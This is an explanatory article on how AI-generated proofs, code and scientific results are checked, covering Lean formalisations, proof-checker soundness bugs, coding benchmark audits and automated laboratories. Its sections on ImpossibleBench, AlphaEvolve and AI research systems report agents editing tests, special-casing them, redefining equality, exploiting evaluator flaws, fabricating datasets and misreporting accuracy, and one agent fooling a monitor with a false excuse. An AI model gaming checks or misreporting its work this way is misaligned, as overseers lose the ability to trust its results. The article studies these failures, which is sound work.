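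Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of the Lean, the statement of the goal, though they occasionally suggested priorities. The AI agents posed and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems, and usually had other agents check that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. These checks caught several false statements early. Lean's kernel could not have caught them because it only checks finished proofs, and a failed attempt to prove a false lemma looks much like a failed attempt to prove a true but hard one.

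Anthropic reports that in the first attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, despite strong checking. The run succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which, so that each agent can see what to prove next.

The result added no new theorem to mathematics, as Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to do the same work, points out in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He values it for what it shows about formalisation, the translation of mathematics into a form a computer can check.

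Axiom Math's project two months later did change the mathematical record. Its subject was the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

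Most of the errors this exposed in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing hypotheses. Axiom also counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, the most substantial of them in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A key claim in Walter's 1986 proof, one of the theorem's published proofs, was false, and the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). The theorem itself is true, and Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that closed the gap.

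In November 2026 Axiom's agents also formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the original is about 7,654 pages long and the Lean version has 16 million lines.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof proves its statement. Whether the statement says what its author meant is a separate question. Suppose an agent has to formalise Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and writes this:

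```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) (he : Even n) :
  ∃ p q : ℕ, (p.Prime ∧ q.Prime) → p + q = n
```

Lean accepts this statement without an error. It means that for every such n there are numbers p and q for which, if both are prime, their sum is n. Choosing 4 for both p and q proves it, because 4 is not prime and an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The kernel will therefore accept a proof of a few lines that has nothing to do with sums of primes. The intended statement has "and" (∧) where this one has an arrow.

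A formula copied symbol for symbol from a textbook may also mean something slightly different in Lean. In the natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, and 1 divided by 0 as 0, so that every expression has a value.

A reader doesn't have to inspect all 13 million lines of the Fermat proof for such slips. If an intermediate lemma is misstated, the kernel accepts the proof only if the rest of it works with the lemma as written. Only the final statement and the definitions it uses have to match what people mean. For Fermat's Last Theorem, those definitions cover whole numbers, addition and powers, and Mathlib already contained the statement.

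Other statements take much more work. According to Tan, expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of the key intermediate theorem in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier formalisation of a result by Peter Scholze. When OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined, a committee of five outside physicists checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem. The formal proof has about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee said of the 1,147-page version in ordinary language that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Confidence in the result therefore depends on the kernel to check the reasoning and on five people's judgement that the formal statement matches the problem.

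The most thorough public check so far was of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean and Mathlib communities published jointly the next day, confirmed that the proof is correct and gave four grounds. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, and several proof checkers had accepted the proof. Software can do all of this except vet the formal statement.

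### Bugs in the checker

The communities used several checkers because Lean's kernel is a program and has had bugs. A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Anything can be derived from a false statement, so one such bug is enough to "prove" any theorem.

Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. Carneiro explains that the developers extended the kernel for Lean 4 to make it faster, adding among other things direct support for nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. These extensions introduced some soundness bugs. The rewrite also made the old external checkers, separate programs that recheck Lean's proofs, unusable. Carneiro therefore wrote a new one, Lean4Lean, and found a soundness bug in the official kernel while working to verify Lean4Lean.

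In July 2026 two more kernel bugs became known within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and the bug let a malicious one interfere with the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release note for the fix, notes that such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator extracts the proof as plain data before checking it, and confirms that it proves the intended statement.

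The second bug did get past comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you eventually reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean and an external checker called nanoda both accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. Lean's kernel handled nested inductive types incompletely, so it did not type-check part of the proof. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a small example and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

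Kumar's proof exploited the kernel's bug, which Nanoda did not share, and an unrelated bug in Nanoda, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for having several checkers, which is that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Kumar's proof weakens this argument. Several checkers protect well against accidents, but an attacker can find one bug in each and combine them, so a second checker only adds the effort of finding a second bug.

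A third case, in September, arose outside the kernel. Lean can settle some questions by running compiled code instead of having the kernel work through the calculation. The security company Trail of Bits, experimenting with GPT-5.6, found a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition, and used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The problem was visible in Lean's list of the axioms the proof used, because a proof that relies on compiled code depends on an extra axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

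The Riemann proof was built with version 4.33.1. But Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof's main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, so this bug could not have helped it pass.

*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the false Collatz result, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more checkers (there are now 36) and simplifying the logic that checkers must implement.

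They also wanted a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how one was developed. Joachim Breitner's first attempt justified every step of a Lean proof in set theory as it ran, which was too slow. A later program, con-leche, comes with a general proof, relative to set theory, that it can never accept a false theorem. It was ready just in time for the Riemann proof, which it accepted. Unlike an additional ordinary checker, con-leche addresses not only possible bugs in the code that implements Lean's logic but also the worry that the logic itself might be inconsistent.

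### Would anyone notice?

In September 2026, before con-leche and the Riemann proof, two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether a flawed proof would get past expert reviewers. One of them predicts that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator but is flawed, either because it exploits a bug or because the statement is subtly wrong. The prediction counts only if at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss the proof and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to find.

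In support of the prediction, the bettor argues that AI companies have every reason to train models on Lean, because it offers a clean reward, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Security experience also suggests that complicated software always has another vulnerability. OpenAI has reported several soundness bugs to Lean's developers, but the bettor doesn't know whether its staff searched for all of them or found some when a model was hacking its reward. The bettor concedes that anyone who read the Collatz proof, including Claude, could easily spot the trick, but expects later ones to be better hidden.

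The other bettor, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but doubts that a trick could survive two days of expert attention. Interfering with Lean takes unusual commands, which reviewers can search for. A proof that exploits the kernel must also pass through an exported file of plain data, which reviewers can examine safely with as many tools as they like. Tricks tend to fail when examined in other forms. When someone wrote out the faulty definition in the Collatz proof as ordinary source code and had Lean read it, Lean reported an error. The bettor does worry about a small trick buried in an enormous proof, and admits to having thought less about misleading statements.

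So far the evidence supports the sceptic. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had seen agents try to exploit bugs in Lean only when people had asked them to. The response to the Riemann proof also showed how much scrutiny an important result can attract in a day. Sutherland alone had Lean's kernel recheck all 175,187 of its modules within hours.

But the bet is about published proofs, and a training run is much more exposed to kernel bugs. It may involve a huge number of proofs that no person reads, and a model that happened to find a bug would be rewarded every time it used the bug. Systematic false accepts of this kind did lasting damage in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. Running a second checker during training would catch a model that had found one bug, and a checker like con-leche would leave far fewer bugs to find.

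### Verified programs

Proof assistants can also check proofs that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Lean and Dafny can both do this. Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer writes the specification next to the code and an automatic solver tries to fill in the proof. Writing these proofs has taken too much work for most software. Tan reports that in published projects the proof is often three to ten times as long as the program.

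AI is reducing the work that formal verification takes. Yao gave GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, tools for searching Mathlib and up to 50 model calls per task. It met 95.0% of 423 Lean specifications, writing both a program and a proof that Lean accepted. The specifications were supplied, so the result is little help in judging whether models can write good ones. Larger projects were still hard at the time. Tan reported weak early results on tasks from a verified cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses.

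Tan trained openly available models to write Dafny programs, with the verifier's verdict as the reward, and the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Inspection showed that Dafny had checked the programs correctly, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work in response to the verifier's messages, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, which is lower than 58.1% but reflects more real ability.

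Even with a good specification, a proof covers only part of a running system. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on vast numbers of strange inputs to try to make it fail. The theorems and documentation were removed first, so that the agent would not give up if it learned that the code was verified.

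In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere. Nobody had proved anything about the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, and it ran out of memory on a malformed archive. The other fault was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on, so it affected other programs as well. The theorem about compression remained true, but it would also be true of a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, and it puts no limit on time or memory.

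Developers can extend the proofs to more of the system, but at some point they usually have to connect verified code to unverified code. Amazon Web Services faces this with Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Cedar has a formal specification in Lean, but customers use a version written in Rust, and Amazon's engineers rely on extensive testing to check that the two agree.

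## Executable checks: tests, scores and answer keys

Few programs come with a proof, so developers usually find out whether code works by running it. Executable checks compare the result of running an agent's work with a stored expectation, which can take four forms:

- A unit test stores an input together with the output that the code should produce, for instance that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3.
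- A held-out score compares predictions with data that the agent never saw, such as the sale prices of houses that the developer kept out of the training set.
- An exact objective is a quantity that a program can calculate for any proposed solution, such as the length of a delivery route. The stored expectation is then the best value anyone has reached so far.
- A reference answer, or answer key, is a known solution that a program compares with the agent's answer.

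### What a pass certifies

Code that passes its unit tests has behaved correctly on the tested inputs, but it may still fail on others. A program that fails on 1 input in 1,000 will pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time, and a developer would need roughly 3,000 random tests for a 95% chance of exposing the fault. Programmers do better by deliberately testing awkward inputs, such as an empty list, but this catches only the kinds of fault they thought of.

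Luck can also inflate held-out scores. Suppose 1,000 prediction models guess at random on 100 yes-or-no cases. They average 50%, but there is an 83% chance that at least one scores 65% or more. An agent that keeps the best of many attempts is therefore selecting partly for luck, and only a test on fresh data can measure how good the winner is.

When an objective is computed exactly, a solution can't get a better score by luck. If a route visits every address and is 412 kilometres long, its length is the same however many routes the agent tried first. The calculation doesn't show that no shorter route exists, or that distance was the right thing to minimise. An answer that matches an answer key may still come from wrong reasoning, and the key itself may be wrong.

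### Searching for programs

AI systems have found new mathematics by searching against exact objectives. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with an evaluator written by the user. The system shows the model two of the better programs found so far, and the model writes a third. The evaluator runs the new program and stores it with its score, or discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result.

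One problem FunSearch worked on was finding large cap sets. In eight dimensions, a cap set is a collection of lists of eight numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists lie on a line. FunSearch found one with 512 members, more than anyone had found before. For any two members, exactly one other list lies on the same line, so a program can verify the set by checking, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that this third list is not in the set. Finding the set was much harder. Only 4 of 140 runs succeeded, and the results took around a million samples from the model.

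The successor, AlphaEvolve, rewrites whole files of code instead of a single function (Novikov, Ruiz and colleagues, white paper, 2025). *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) usually uses it to evolve programs that search for a solution, rather than programs that write one down. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and is scored on the best solution it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

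One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to fit 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. *DeltaEvolve* (2026), a paper on a later system, gives details of a starting program and an evaluator for this problem. The search works as follows:

1. The starting program arranges the 11 hexagons in a fixed grid, inside an outer hexagon whose side R is 8.
2. The language model reads some of the better programs so far and writes a modified one.
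3. The evaluator runs the new program, which outputs the position and angle of each small hexagon and the size of the outer one.
4. The evaluator checks that every small hexagon lies inside the outer one and that none of the 55 pairs overlap. Two hexagons are separate if there is some direction in which their shadows don't overlap, and testing the directions at right angles to their sides is enough.
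5. If the packing is valid, its score is 1/R, so a smaller outer hexagon scores higher. The system keeps the better programs and returns to step 2.

The starting program scores 0.125. According to R&D World, the previous record was a side of about 3.943, which Maurizio Morandi found in 2015. AlphaEvolve reduced this to 3.931, which raises the score from 0.2536 to 0.2544. The evaluator certifies that 11 hexagons fit into a hexagon of that size. It can't rule out a smaller outer hexagon, because that would take a proof about every possible arrangement.

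The winning program doesn't need to work for 12 hexagons if the aim is to pack 11. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* makes this point about unsolved problems in general. Machine learning researchers normally worry about overfitting, which means doing well on the training examples and badly on new ones. When the only goal is to solve one valuable problem, there are no new examples, so training and testing are the same thing. But developers now also use the 11-hexagon problem to compare search systems, and overfitting matters for that comparison. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) requires code that works for any number of hexagons from 1 to 25.

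Overfitting also mattered when Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to find a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive, because a useful rule has to work on future items. They evolved the rule on one set of generated problems and tested it on others, some with many more items. On the largest problems in a standard collection, it used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for a common rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it.

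A mathematical claim about infinitely many cases needs more than a held-out test. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions that worked for every prime of a certain kind that Georgiev and colleagues tested. They then had a second AI system, Deep Think, prove that it works for all such primes, and a third, AlphaProof, translate the proof into Lean. The proof for four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand. In another problem, AlphaEvolve's sets seemed to beat a known growth rate for primes around a billion, but Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the examples and would not last as the primes grew.

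Program search also needs a score that rewards partial progress. If the evaluator only checked whether a packing beat the record, nearly every early program would fail, and the system would have no basis for choosing which to keep. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch for this reason.

### A score better than the optimum

An evaluator that calculates exactly can still be exploited if it measures the wrong thing. Georgiev and colleagues report several cases in which AlphaEvolve exploited a flaw in the evaluator. One they describe in detail concerns the smallest number of triangles a network of points can contain when a given share of the possible connections is present. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved that the answer is a curve made of arcs that bulge upwards.

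AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks, each plotted as one point on a graph of triangles against connections. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area giving a better score. But a straight line between two points on an upward-bulging arc runs below the arc, through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible, which gave it a better score than the proven optimum.

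Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for every network, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve. They had noticed the mistake because the answer was already known, and on an open problem they might have mistaken the same score for a discovery.

### Audits of coding benchmarks

Tests in real software projects are less exact than the hexagon evaluator, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. SWE-bench Verified uses such tests to grade agents on 500 tasks that experts had screened for faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

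They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, that wasn't in the task description, so a working fix failed if it used any other name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't include. One task was to fix a single problem in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

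The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved honestly, a perfect agent would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the rate of flaws among the others may be quite different.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly specify, but the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the problem's wording for at least some tasks, so a pass may reflect memorization as well as skill.

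OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Of these, researchers working with AI agents judged 200 broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Besides unreasonable demands, the reviewers found tests that covered too little and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the researchers working with agents did so in 4.1%.

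Over eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 of 731 tasks. If 200 to 249 of the tasks are broken, only 482 to 531 are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100. It could have passed them with incomplete repairs, by guessing unstated requirements, or from memory.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

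METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether code that passes the tests is good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), it recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 296 patches written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

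The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores. Even after this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

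Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had wrongly accepted them. The maintainers turned down others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, faults the tests were not meant to catch. The agents also had only one attempt and could not respond to comments the way a human contributor can. METR therefore presents the result as a warning against reading benchmark scores too literally, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

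METR found few cases where tests rejected a correct patch. Maintainers reviewed some failed patches covering 27 problems and found a valid repair for only one problem. OpenAI's much higher figure came from tasks that a strong model kept failing. Its reviewers also asked whether the tests could reject any correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches. The two results are compatible if most failed patches are wrong and the unfair tests are concentrated among the tasks that strong models still fail.

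### Cheating on impossible tasks

An agent that can see the tests may write code that passes them without solving the problem. It's hard to measure how often this happens, because cheating and honest programs both pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using tests that no honest solution can pass, so any program that passes must have cheated.

They changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, they altered one expected result, for example from f(2) = 4 to f(2) = 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added the contradictory one, so no ordinary function could pass both. They instructed the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the agent had broken the instructions. Each version had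 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or counted the test's calls to a function so that the second call would return a different answer. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text, so two contradictory comparisons both succeeded.

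These rates are for tasks that no agent could complete honestly, so they don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary work. The models are also more than a year old. The experiment does show that a test can give the right result for all honest code and still pass code written to defeat it, and training can reinforce that kind of shortcut.

### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

With an answer key, the agent has no tests to tamper with, but somebody has to supply the right answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Many of the answers were formulas, which can take many equivalent forms, so the researchers asked for numbers instead. In one problem, the agent must use supplied values, such as a refractive index of 1.5, to calculate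 the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid.

GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 of the 50 problems right after the researchers revised the answer key. Its initial score was lower. When Chandra and colleagues examined the answers they had marked wrong, they found subtle errors in several of the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every one of those cases. Two other problems had left a convention unstated, so the researchers changed the key to accept each convention the agents had used.

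As agents become more capable, a mismatch is more likely to come from an error in the answer key. Checking mismatches exposes these errors, but not cases where the agent's answer and the key are wrong in the same way. Experts had to check the mismatches, so the final score depended on their judgement as well as the automatic comparison.

For data analysis, a published result can serve as the answer key, but the paper may not determine a single answer. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents tried to reproduce a 2022 study of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. That study measured the spread of the stars as about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or 8,800 light years. The agents confirmed that the stars cluster towards the centre but could not consistently reproduce the number.

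Wang and colleagues identified three choices that the published method left open: which stars to include, whether to leave out part of the sky, and whether to correct a small systematic error in the telescope's distance measurements. The first choice had three options and the others had two each, giving 12 possible analyses. They specified all 12 in advance and then ran them. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one was about 2.70.

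A strict comparison with the published value would have failed 11 analyses that the paper's description allowed, and it would have passed an agent that found the right combination by chance. The 2022 paper mentioned the correction to the distances, but the agents did not connect it to the later calculation until they saw from the 12 results how much it mattered. The correction is only 0.02 milliarcseconds, but for a star as far away as the Galaxy's centre, that is about 16% of the shift in position that astronomers use to calculate its distance.

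The 12 analyses concern one number in one paper. Wang and colleagues also examined 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that 11 left at least one necessary choice unspecified. They caution that this doesn't make the papers wrong, and that some of the apparent gaps may come from errors in extracting the text. They have not yet named the models they used, so it is hard to tell how much better a stronger agent would have done.

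### Repairs

Adding tests can catch more wrong programs, but it can also fail more correct ones if the tests require the details of one particular solution, as the `get_annotation` test did. A good test must check everything the description requires and nothing else, and OpenAI needed several rounds of expert review to find out how often the existing tests failed to do this. AI agents now make such reviews cheaper, though on SWE-Bench Pro the agents reported fewer problems than the engineers did.

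Hiding the tests cut cheating on ImpossibleBench almost to zero. It also lowered scores on the original tasks, because honest agents use tests to find their mistakes. Unstated requirements become a bigger problem when tests are hidden, since the agent can't find out what those requirements are. The tests also don't stay hidden if the repairs are public and end up in the training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

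A hardened environment lets the agent read and run the tests but not change them. Zhong and colleagues found that this kept most of the benefit of visible tests and worked well against models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests. Read-only access doesn't stop an agent from writing code that recognises a test or redefines what "equal" means.

Zhong and colleagues found that some models cheated much less when they could end a task by asking for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on the shorter problems, but left it at 54% on the SWE-bench tasks.

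Developers can also have another model check the record of each run for cheating. In the same study, these monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an agent described its wrong code as necessary for compatibility with older versions, and the monitor accepted that explanation.

OpenAI now favours new tasks that experts write in private, which keeps the solutions out of training data. It points to GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in which trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. Reviewers can accept a correct solution that a test might reject, but their grades are opinions rather than executable checks.

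## Physical checks: measurements, laboratories and simulators

A physical check gets its result from the world, so it can settle questions that nobody has answered before, whereas tests and answer keys contain only what somebody wrote into them. If an agent predicts that a powder will conduct electricity, the meter's reading depends on the powder and the meter, not on the agent's confidence, the quality of its prose or how often its training data repeat the claim.

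This advantage disappears if the agent reports the reading itself, so the grader needs a record taken directly from the instrument. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes a test by Nihar Shah and colleagues of two AI systems that do machine-learning research. The researchers had added noise to a dataset, which made perfect accuracy impossible, yet one system reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100%. Both systems apparently invented datasets at times and wrote in their reports that they had used the originals.

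Even a genuine record needs interpreting. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the conditions an agent orders, the conditions that occur, and the conditions the instruments record. For example, an agent might order a furnace to heat a sample to 900 degrees, but the furnace reaches only 850 and a faulty thermometer shows 900. If the experiment fails, the agent may wrongly blame its hypothesis.

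### CAMEO: a measurement at every step

CAMEO, a system that chose its own X-ray measurements, predates language-model agents and relies on statistical models instead. Kusne, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *On-the-fly Closed-loop Autonomous Materials Discovery via Bayesian Active Learning*, used it to search mixtures of germanium, antimony and tellurium for a better optical memory material. Such a material stores data by switching between a crystalline and a glassy state. The two states are easier to tell apart if their bandgaps, which determine what light they absorb, differ widely.

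The researchers had already deposited 177 compositions as spots on a wafer and scanned them optically. To propose a composition, CAMEO only had to pick a spot:

1. CAMEO estimates which crystal structure forms at each composition, and how uncertain each estimate is. The result is called a phase map.
2. It picks the spot whose measurement should be most useful.
3. It steers an X-ray beam to that spot and records the diffraction pattern, which reveals the crystal structure. Meanwhile a person calculates the bandgap difference from the optical scan.
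4. It adds both results to its data, updates the map and its predictions, and picks the next spot.

CAMEO worked on the map until it was 80% settled, and then searched for the best material. In symbols, it was looking for

x* = argmax g(F(x), P(x))

Here x is a composition, F(x) is the bandgap difference, P(x) is the phase map, and g combines the two. The map helps because a material's properties often peak within one structural region or at the boundary between two.

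On the 19th cycle, after about 10 hours, CAMEO found a composition at such a boundary with a bandgap difference of 0.76 electronvolts, compared with 0.23 for a standard memory material. Measuring all 177 spots would have taken over 90 hours. Kusne and colleagues later measured the remaining spots and replayed the search 100 times. On average, CAMEO was up to about 20 cycles ahead of the best alternative, a standard method that ignored the phase map. They reproduced the material on other wafers and built a memory device that survived 30,000 switching cycles.

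Each measurement could correct a wrong prediction before CAMEO chose the next spot. This is an in-loop check, one whose result decides the system's next step. Ding and colleagues found no language-model system in their sample with an externally validated in-loop check.

### ChatBattery: a measurement only at the end

*Expert-Guided LLM Reasoning for Battery Discovery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes ChatBattery, which used laboratory tests only to check its final candidates. The goal was to improve NMC811, a widely used material for the positive electrode of lithium-ion batteries. GPT-3.5 proposed new formulas, and a program kept those with a higher theoretical capacity, which it calculated from lithium content and molecular weight. Later prompts suggested lighter elements, which automatically raise the calculated capacity.

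The search produced 89 distinct candidates. Filters for electrical charge and number of elements cut these to 20, and a language model chose three by comparing their voltages in pairs. All three then passed a check in which a learned model of atomic energies predicted that their total energies were negative. Almost any solid would pass this check, since a negative total energy means little more than that the atoms hold together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that passing does not guarantee that a material can be made.

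Chemists then made the three materials and measured how much charge they stored per gram:

| Material | Theoretical capacity (mAh/g) | Measured capacity (mAh/g) |
|---|---|---|
| NMC811 | 275.5 | 135 |
| NMC-SiMg | 294.7 | 174 |
| NMC-SiCa | 287.3 | 169 |
| NMC-MgB | 293.1 | 160 |

All three beat NMC811 under the same test conditions, which is good evidence for the main claim. But the formula predicted their performance poorly. It predicted gains of 4% to 7%, while the measured gains were 19% to 29%, and it ranked NMC-MgB above NMC-SiCa when the reverse was true. ChatBattery couldn't use these measurements because they were made after the search had ended. Nobody measured the other 86 candidates, and some of them may have been better.

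Chemists used the results by modifying the best material by hand. The lithium-rich version they made, which the AI had not proposed, had 34% more capacity than NMC811.

The reported capacities are from the third charging cycle. A car battery has to last many hundreds of cycles, and three cycles can't show whether the new materials would last that long.

### A-Lab and the materials that were not new

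A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, measured its products to determine whether to try another recipe, but relied on software to interpret the measurements (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). Its targets were compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Models trained on published syntheses proposed recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and took an X-ray diffraction pattern of the product. Software then compared the pattern with the one calculated for the target. If the target made up more than half of the product, A-Lab recorded a success. Otherwise, an algorithm proposed another recipe.

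The A-Lab team originally claimed to have made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the published X-ray diffraction patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new.

Their main objection concerned the arrangement of the atoms. The predicted compounds were ordered, meaning that each kind of metal atom had its own positions in the crystal. In real solids, different metals often share positions at random, and chemists already knew disordered versions of many of the predicted compounds. One example is an oxide of lead, tin and antimony. X-rays scatter off electrons, and tin and antimony atoms have almost the same number of them, so the ordered and disordered versions of the oxide give almost identical X-ray patterns. A good match therefore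 couldn't show that A-Lab had made the new, ordered version rather than the known, disordered one.

In other cases, X-ray measurements could distinguish the ordered and disordered versions. The ordered form of one magnesium nickel oxide should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern lacked it. A-Lab's team had replaced the predicted structure with a disordered one when fitting the pattern, and still counted the result as a success.

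Leeman and colleagues found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the 36 products that the team had classed as full successes:

- For 24 products, there was no evidence of the predicted order, and a known disordered version could explain the result.
- For 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one too poorly to support any conclusion.
- For 8, the team had fitted a different structure from the predicted one.
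- Three were compounds that other chemists had already reported.

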